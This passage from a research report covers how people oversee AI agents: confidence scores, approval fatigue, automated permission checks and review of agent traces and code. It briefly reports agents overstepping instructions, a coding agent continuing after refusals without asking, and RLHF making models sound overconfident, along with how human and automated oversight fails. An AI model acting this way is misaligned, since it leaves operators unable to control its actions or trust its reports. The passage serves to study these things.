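People recovered fully from the misplaced hedges but not from the confident errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues' study of numerical scores also found lasting harm from confident errors, but the harm from underconfidence was nearly as persistent. The groups in the hedging study were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some of the people the agent misled most.

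### When the evidence is one click away

Later experiments, in 2025 and 2026, changed the design. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) tested other features of an answer on 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response listed sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can take such a contradiction as a warning even if the model expresses no doubt.

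In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) combined a model's stated certainty with evidence that people could easily check. They had 208 people judge eight claims from fact-checking websites with the help of Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from 2024. For each claim, people saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes the same experiment as a chapter, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

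People used the verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below. Following the certainty score was a mistake in this experiment, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that high certainty was no more common with right verdicts than with wrong ones. Whether the verdict was right had a larger effect. People used 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, evidently because they had read the documents. Nearly two-thirds of them opened both documents for every claim, and they said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, compared with 31% for the certainty score.

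The scores were also hard to interpret. In one example, the model judged a claim false with 31% certainty. The score was based on how spread out the model's probabilities were, which nobody could have guessed from the screen. Someone who took it for the probability that the verdict was right would conclude that the claim was more likely true and that the model should have given the opposite verdict. People answering medical questions in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) had a similar problem, and several complained that they couldn't tell where the certainty values came from.

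In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an explanation checked less but did not rely more on wrong verdicts. Among people who saw only the verdict and the score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw an explanation. All three groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates, between 32% and 39%. In the 2025 result, by contrast, explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. The effort needed to check may explain the difference. Warren and colleagues note that people in earlier studies opened linked sources in at most 28% of cases, whereas their own participants had the documents on the same screen.

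### Choosing between two AIs

Experts with something to win may respond to an agent's confidence differently from paid online participants. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams that each had two AI agents. Other contestants had built the 16 available agents from models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024 and 2025. On one type of question, the team gave its own answer, saw each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation, and then gave a final answer.

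The teams were right 43% of the time at first and 82% at the end. A randomly chosen agent was right 59% of the time. One researcher watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave for their decisions. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in 55% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35%, an explanation in 4.4%, and a confidence score in 2.2%.

Ignoring the scores seems to have been sensible. When teams did go by confidence, they were right 52% of the time, though they did so too rarely for the figure to be precise. When a team and an agent disagreed, using the agent's confidence to choose between their answers was also little better than chance. The agents' builders produced the scores by different methods, so scores from different agents weren't on the same scale. In one example, an agent with 93% confidence named the wrong chemical element, while one with 87% named the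 right one.

Agreement between the agents was a better guide. Comparing two agents' answers resembles asking one model the same question repeatedly, but agents built from different models are less likely to share a misconception. Teams switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both agents gave it and 45% of the time when only one did. Gor and colleagues report that decisions based on agreement were always right, but also that teams gave up more than 10% of their correct answers when both agents agreed on a wrong one. Those two results are hard to reconcile, so agreement was probably a strong but imperfect signal.

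Explanations mattered more than the teams' stated reasons suggest. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But they also favoured explanations with superficial features, such as quotations or words repeated from the question. A language model's rating of whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question was a better predictor that the answer was right. The researchers didn't vary any features experimentally, so these are associations. They examined 57 features, so a few of the associations may be due to chance.

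Confidence seemed to matter much less to the trivia players than to the fact-checkers, who said they had used it in 31% of decisions, but the two figures measure different things. The fact-checkers ticked a list of what they had used, while the trivia players may have noticed a score without mentioning it. The fact-checkers also had only one AI, so they couldn't compare its answer with another's. Only the fact-checking study varied the stated certainty independently of whether the answer was right, so it gives stronger evidence that a score changes behaviour.

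### Confidence on agent tasks

When a language model carries out a task with many steps, its confidence should reflect the chance that the whole task succeeded. If a task has 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the agent never repairs a mistake, the chance that every step is right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. An agent that judged the result by its confidence in each step would be badly overconfident.

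Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. After each task, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence that it had succeeded.

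Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks, but it didn't improve noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An operator can therefore rely more on a recent agent's average confidence, but on open-ended tasks the scores may not help her choose which results to check.

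Greater accuracy may explain some of the improvement in calibration, because an agent that always states 90% confidence is well calibrated once it succeeds 90% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers have also trained models for calibration.

Faulty tests can make agents look worse calibrated than they are. For example, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Calibration scores improved when Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks.

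They also ran each task five times and found that agents often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. An operator who sees a single run can't tell whether the agent would succeed again. She could repeat the task to find out, but she would have to pay for every run and then judge whether different-looking results were equally good. On GAIA, both calibration and discrimination got modestly worse as tasks became harder. That is a reason for caution about jobs that take an agent many hours, but two tests, each with one way of running the agent, are too little evidence to estimate how large the problem would be.

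### How training affects expressions of confidence

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues found that the GPT and Llama 2 models they tested used more hedges than confident phrases before this training, and more confident phrases than hedges after it.

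They then tested an open reward model on answers to questions about capital cities that began with phrases such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by confident phrases at 0.82 and hedges at −1.86. The human choices used to train the model showed a much weaker preference against hedges, which appeared in 4.5% of the responses people preferred and 5.0% of those they rejected.

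People may have rejected the hedged responses because they were looking for the better answer, not because they disliked hedging, since hedged answers from 2023 models were wrong more often than confident ones. But a language model can raise its score by dropping the hedge without correcting the answer.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two other causes. People tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so feedback may train models to write them, and longer explanations made users more confident. A model also writes its explanation to fit an answer it has already committed to, so the explanation may sound more certain than the probabilities behind the answer.

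The way developers score answers can add to the pressure. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model does best by always guessing. The Brier score, one of Rabanser and colleagues' measures, removes this incentive by penalising the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, its average penalty is

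0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

If the model states 95%, the average penalty is 0.36. The average penalty is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right, whatever that chance is, so a developer training with this score would reward accurate confidence instead of bold guessing.

Zhou and colleagues propose changing the human feedback instead. Developers could add more examples of well-placed hedges, or help raters notice their bias against uncertainty when they compare responses. The researchers didn't test these ideas and warn that simply reversing some of the human choices could introduce new biases.

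A developer can also change the wording without retraining the model. In Steyvers and colleagues' method, the developer reads the model's internal confidence and then prompts it to write an explanation with a matching phrase. This requires two requests for each answer and access to the model's probabilities. The developer also has to decide at what level of confidence "somewhat sure" should begin. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how users in a particular setting respond to each phrase and using the results to set the boundaries, with stricter ones where mistakes are more serious. Since people read plain statements as confident, Zhou and colleagues recommend that models use such statements only when confidence is high.

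There is little evidence yet on whether the wording of ordinary answers conveys confidence more accurately now that calibration has improved. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for a numerical confidence rating after it had finished, but most users read answers that the model was never asked to rate.

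## How people approve or stop an AI agent's actions

Most of the agents discussed so far gave an answer and left the operator to act on it. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code also acts on its own answers. To fix a failing test, it reads and edits files and runs commands on the operator's computer. One wrong command can delete her work or publish a password, so she has to supervise the agent while it runs.

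People can approve an agent's risky actions one at a time, or let it run and interrupt it if it goes wrong. With approval, the agent stops before doing anything that might cause harm and shows a prompt, usually the text of a command with buttons to allow or refuse it. This lets the person check every risky action before it happens, but they have to make a decision each time. Interrupting takes no effort while things go well, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before the person has read it.

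Many people let an agent run certain commands without asking for approval. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing this, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports almost the same rate, 97.1%, for Amazon's coding agent Kiro over one week, in which it asked before 15.8% of its actions. Anthropic and Amazon both suspect approval fatigue, where people who face many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

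The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is catching harmful requests. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses all 20, plus 10 harmless ones by mistake, approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 19 of the 20 harmful ones.

Amazon's own data show that approval rates can be high without fatigue. Kiro now offers an automated review, in which a language model judges any action that the user's rules don't cover. In a week of internal use, the model let about 97% of these actions run, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. It can't get tired, yet it approved about the same share as people did, though the people and actions in the two samples differed.

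Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. People may well read plans more closely. But a plan contains many decisions, and rejecting it may only mean asking for changes. If a plan had 16 steps, and people objected to each with a 3% chance, they would reject

1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup> = 39%

of plans without examining any step more carefully than they examine a single command.

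### One dangerous command

A better test of care is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers whom a research vendor had hired for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a model that decides whether to block an action.

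| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while the check blocked 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Totals that Anthropic published imply that both stopped 137 of the commands and neither stopped 110.

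Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's success rate didn't change with session length.

This is much stronger evidence of carelessness than the 97% approval rate, because a careful reader should have refused nearly all of these commands. With so many testers, the 13.6% figure is precise to within about two percentage points for people in this situation, but it may not apply to developers working on their own projects.

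The testers had no project of their own at risk, so by the rule for when a check is worth making, they had little reason to examine the prompts. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and some interviewees likewise said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment.

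Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start. Any fatigue that built up during the session can explain only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It built the check and published the study when it announced that the check would become the default for new sessions on several plans. A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so the comparison also needs to include how often the check blocks ordinary ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in its employees' work.

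That version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Some of the 52 were on the list because an employee had refused them, so people working on real projects do catch some dangerous actions, though we can't tell from the list what share they catch. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

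The company also compared sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, a model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But people chose how to supervise their agents, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The flagged sessions may also differ from ordinary ones.

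### When harmful requests are common

People refused far more bad requests in two smaller experiments from 2026. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had adults from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The table covers the people in Yan's study who had to approve every action and those in the other study who saw ordinary approval prompts.

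| Study | People | Bad requests per person | Bad requests refused | Good requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 planted among many | 13.6% | – |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% | 91.7% |

One likely reason for the difference is how often bad requests appeared. Someone who has refused two of the last five requests will probably read the sixth. Real users rarely see bad requests, so Anthropic's study is closer to ordinary use in this respect. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers who seldom see a violation may behave differently.

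Definitions of a bad request also differed. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task, including some that many users would welcome, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. In that study, 88% of people allowed the call, but only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling. The overall refusal rate therefore understates how well people stopped actions they objected to.

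For another group in Yan's study, an automated check approved eight of the harmless actions, so people saw ten prompts instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than people who saw every prompt. Seeing fewer prompts didn't make people more careful, although 18 are probably too few to tire anyone.

### Fatigue, experience and uninformative prompts

Developers describe approval fatigue. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests in Salerno and colleagues' survey, nearly half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said they often approved requests without much thought because of deadlines.

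People may also become less careful because they have learned that most requests are harmless. After 50 harmless requests in a row, a Bayesian who started with a flat prior would give the next one a 51/52, or about 98%, chance of being harmless. Rest would relieve fatigue but wouldn't change this estimate. Reading the prompt may still be worthwhile. If it takes five seconds, catches 80% of harmful commands and saves two hours of repairs for each one caught, it saves time on average when more than about one request in 1,150 is harmful.

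Reading an approval prompt helps only if the prompt shows what the action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effects clear, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. These reports can't show how often approval prompts prevent harm, because people seldom report harm that was prevented.

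Sometimes an approval prompt leaves out relevant information from several steps earlier. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully has no reason to refuse.

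In one experiment, people who saw ordinary approval prompts took a median of 16 seconds per decision and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A second group, who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, took 39 seconds and approved 33%. A third group's display also put the relevant steps together and stated the action's consequence. They approved 24%, though the difference between the second and third groups could be due to chance. Many of these bad approvals therefore happened because people lacked information, and paying more attention to the ordinary prompt wouldn't have prevented them.

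### Letting the agent run

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records from Claude Code and found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

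Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when needed rather than by approving each action. That is plausible, but interruptions could increase even if people monitored less. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request or by interrupting. Once she turns off the approval prompts, she can only interrupt. Suppose a new user refuses a request in 6% of turns and interrupts in another 5%, stopping the agent in 11% of turns. If she later turns off the prompts and interrupts in 9% of turns, she interrupts nearly twice as often but stops the agent less often overall.

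Anthropic says experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. It also notes that new users start with approval prompts switched on, so some of the change may come from the default settings. People who stay for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who quit after ten. The averages don't show whether the people who turn off approvals are the same ones who interrupt more.

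Many interruptions are ordinary steering, so they are weak evidence of whether people would notice a dangerous action. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, people already had enough help to continue alone.

To show that monitoring is better targeted, researchers would need to know what share of the agent's mistakes people stop and how often people interrupt it needlessly. An experiment could plant an error in sessions without prompts, as Anthropic did with the dangerous command. A count of interruptions, like the approval rate, is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks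 doubled. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, since people may watch one job closely and leave another alone.

Interrupting works best when harm builds up slowly, as when an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program. It also lets the operator explain what she objects to, whereas refusing a request may block only one way of doing what she objects to. One developer who was interviewed refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking but continued the task, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still following the refusals.

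A person has to approve an action that can't be undone before the agent takes it. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimates that they make up 0.8% of actions by agents that other companies and developers run on its models. One example is sending an email to a customer.

### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also stop itself when it is unsure. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to seek approval before an action (11%).

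Claude's questions work somewhat like low confidence scores. Claude asks more of them on harder tasks, which suggests that it can recognise difficulty. This doesn't show that it asks at the right point within a task, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

An operator who checks an agent's work only when it asks a question is assuming that silence means the work is fine, much like someone who stops watching a display because no alarm has sounded. If the agent is confident but wrong, it won't ask. The operator can use its questions to decide where to look first, but they aren't evidence that the rest of the work is safe.

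### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Some developers may approve actions quickly because they plan to check the code later. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about how they approved actions and reviewed code. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

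Counting anyone who approved even one kind of action without close review makes the habit look more general than it was. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, harmless action this way can also be reasonable. The answers are self-reported, and people may understate habits that sound careless.

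Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no link between the freedom developers gave and the safeguards they used. This doesn't fit well with the idea that experienced users simply replace approval with better monitoring. But 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and the study didn't test whether these were the people who approved actions quickly. Respondents intervened more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

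Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve actions freely may run into more incidents, so the difference doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless.

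Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a list gives people something concrete to check, while with an approval prompt they have to predict what an action will do. But inspecting the code afterwards can't replace checking the actions, because an agent may copy a password to an outside service or delete a database without leaving a trace in the code. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a record of what their agents had done.

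## How people review an AI agent's finished work

Once an agent has finished a job, the operator has to decide whether to accept the result. This is harder than judging a single recommendation, like the one a baggage screener gets about a bag, because the agent's result depends on many earlier steps. If someone asks an agent how much annual aquarium passes would save her family, for example, the answer depends on steps such as finding the right website, choosing the right ticket for each child and adding up the prices.

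Suppose a mother asks an agent whether to buy passes for her family. The agent finds day tickets at $35 for adults and $25 for her five-year-old, free entry for her two-year-old, and passes for the whole family at $300. Four visits by two adults and the children would cost 4 × (35 + 35 + 25) = $380, so the agent reports that passes would save $80. But if she is a local resident and residents pay only $25 and $15, four visits cost $260, and she would lose $40 by buying the passes. The agent's prices are real and its arithmetic is correct, but it assumed she wasn't a resident and didn't say so in its answer.

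Her idea of a correct answer may also change as she reads. If she learns that tickets cost more on some days, she may decide that she wanted weekend prices all along. The agent's answer is then wrong because it doesn't meet a requirement she hadn't thought of when she gave it the job.

Few people can check everything an agent produces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees there would need half the working week to read all their agents' output. Some problems also don't show up in the output. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of a literature review that overlooks conflicting evidence. A researcher can't find that gap by checking the papers the agent cited.

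### What people miss in a trace

Many agents provide a trace, a record of their steps that may include screenshots and short explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which controls a web browser, runs code and handles files.

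In the first study, people ran three jobs at once. Among completed attempts, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten searches for tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of savings from aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

The aquarium job produced the errors that were hardest to see. Six times, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that people lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

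Many participants focused on the final answer, and some opened the trace only if something looked wrong. This saves time, but reviewers miss a wrong answer when it looks plausible, as a total based on an estimated ticket price usually does.

People's standards also shifted. One person noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Several added dishes to their order after seeing the menu. Three people realised that aquarium prices varied by day, but they wanted different calculations: an average, the highest price, or weekends only. Clearer initial instructions would have prevented only some of these problems, because people worked out what they wanted partly by looking at the results.

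The second study compared three ways to summarise a trace. People reviewed finished jobs by an agent that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Summary | Flawed results judged correctly | Average time per job |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

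Each type of summary was tested on different jobs, so the flowchart may have done worst because its jobs were harder. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the agent's plan, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page.

### A clearer display, the same missed errors

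For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a link to highlighted evidence in the trace. The agent now used GPT-5, a model from 2025. Each person judged eight results, four with an ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the results were wrong. The counts in the next table were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

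| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of errors with the ordinary trace as with the new display. Their accuracy was slightly lower with only the trace because they rejected two correct results. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but so few people took part that this could be due to chance.

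The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people felt less sure about the wrong results they accepted than about the right ones, so they could have used their doubts to choose which results to check again. With the new display, they felt about equally sure of both. The comparison includes only 11 wrongly accepted results for each display, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

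The ticks may have contributed, because the researchers marked the requirements by hand but followed the agent's own record. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, people saw a green tick beside it. The tick added no independent evidence, much as a longer explanation can make people more confident without helping them pick out right answers.

The study may also have understated the display's benefit. People could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which works equally well with either display. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

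### Code that passes its checks

Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read about it, but a successful run may prove little. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. For two others, its code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. For the remaining two, its code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

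The programmers could hand in their work only after the checks passed, so they had to deal with visible failures. They didn't have to look for silent defects, although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them did check. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far each review got:

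| Stage of the review | Silent defects, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages. The largest drop-off was between doing some extra check and testing something that could plausibly be wrong. Many people reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. Under the checking rule, they spent effort on a check that had little chance of finding the error. In five cases, the programmer misread evidence that was on the screen.

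More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People who often delegate work may get better at giving instructions without getting better at spotting defects. The less experienced programmers weren't correspondingly less confident, which makes it harder for them to know when to ask for help.

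Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for outward signs of a good review. Smart glasses tracked the programmers' gaze, a watch recorded heart and breathing measures, and the software logged typing and cursor movements. The heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. Across all the programmers, those who fixed a defect moved their eyes between fewer points per minute. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another moved their eyes between more points per minute for the defect they fixed.

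Time was a better indicator of whether programmers fixed the silent defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on those where they didn't, and they spent a larger share of the longer sessions not typing. Some of the difference may reflect careful thought, but repairing and retesting code also takes time, so the figures can't show that slowing down would have helped the others find the defect. Programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat informative too. Those who fixed only one of their two silent defects rated their checking almost a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they fixed it.

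A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as alertness that quickly faded, but call the evidence suggestive because the second group had only six people. Another reason for doubt is that programmers who hadn't yet met a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of silent defects. If extra alertness had merely worn off, the fix rate after a correct task should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling to 9%.

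After seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, the programmers fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They weren't more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks exposed the defect and they interpreted the results better. One said the feedback had made them suspect a trap. That was sensible because two-thirds of the agent's solutions started out flawed, but people whose agent is usually right would have less reason to be suspicious.

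### Finishing more and understanding less

The Python tasks each involved one function. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a larger task that a technology company had used to assess data-science applicants. Twenty of the company's professionals, including data scientists, designers and product managers, had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave. They thought aloud while working with the coding agent GitHub Copilot, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

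The instructions made clear that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute label. They might, for example, label everyone with long hours and few meetings as likely to leave. If they then let the model predict from hours and meetings, it would just reproduce their rule. Its accuracy could exceed 90%, but participants would learn nothing from it about who leaves. The agent made this mistake, called label leakage, when the researchers gave it the whole task in one prompt.

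Fifteen participants produced a trained model. Eleven of the models had label leakage, and none of those 11 participants noticed. Expertise gave limited protection, since the error appeared in four of the six experts' models and seven of the nine novices' models.

People who stayed more involved finished less of the task (a correlation of −0.59) but understood their work better (a correlation of 0.73). One designer pasted in the instructions, then asked the agent whether the result met all the requirements. The work was complete, but the designer couldn't explain how the model worked and hadn't realised that the data lacked the crucial label. At the other extreme, an expert data scientist understood everything but completed an eighth of the task.

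The time limit probably worsened this trade-off. Real applicants had several days, enough to finish a careful analysis or review an agent's work. Delegating didn't always save time. One expert gave the job to several agents at once and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also likelier to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. People who left the model-building to the agent averaged 52% for validity and those who directed it themselves averaged 62%, but the paper doesn't show that this difference is more than chance. Ma and colleagues also found a difference of about ten points between people with high and low understanding, which wasn't statistically significant. The scoring may also have favoured people who built less, because the researchers left out any item that didn't apply. For example,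 someone who never trained a model couldn't lose marks for leakage.

People who trusted AI more before the task were more confident in the result afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they would be, and none was more involved.

People also overlooked errors for reasons other than delegation. In a separate exercise without AI, they reviewed a flawed analysis supplied by someone else. More than half spotted most of the errors that were apparent from the text, but almost nobody found those that required comparing a claim with the evidence. For example, all 20 people missed that the analysis discussed what a negative correlation would mean after reporting correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero.

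Knowledge of the subject seems to help people work with agents. In an analysis of Claude Code usage, Anthropic found that experts in the task's field succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Coding proficiency mattered less. In data analysis, for example, this expertise includes knowing why a model with 90% accuracy might be worthless.

### When both options are defensible

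A reviewer who finds label leakage has found a mistake, but many choices in a data analysis have more than one reasonable answer. Suppose a farming cooperative wants to know whether an advisory service makes its members more productive. An analyst can count every farm equally, which shows how the service affects a typical member, or give large farms more weight, which shows how it affects total production. The two methods can lead to different conclusions.

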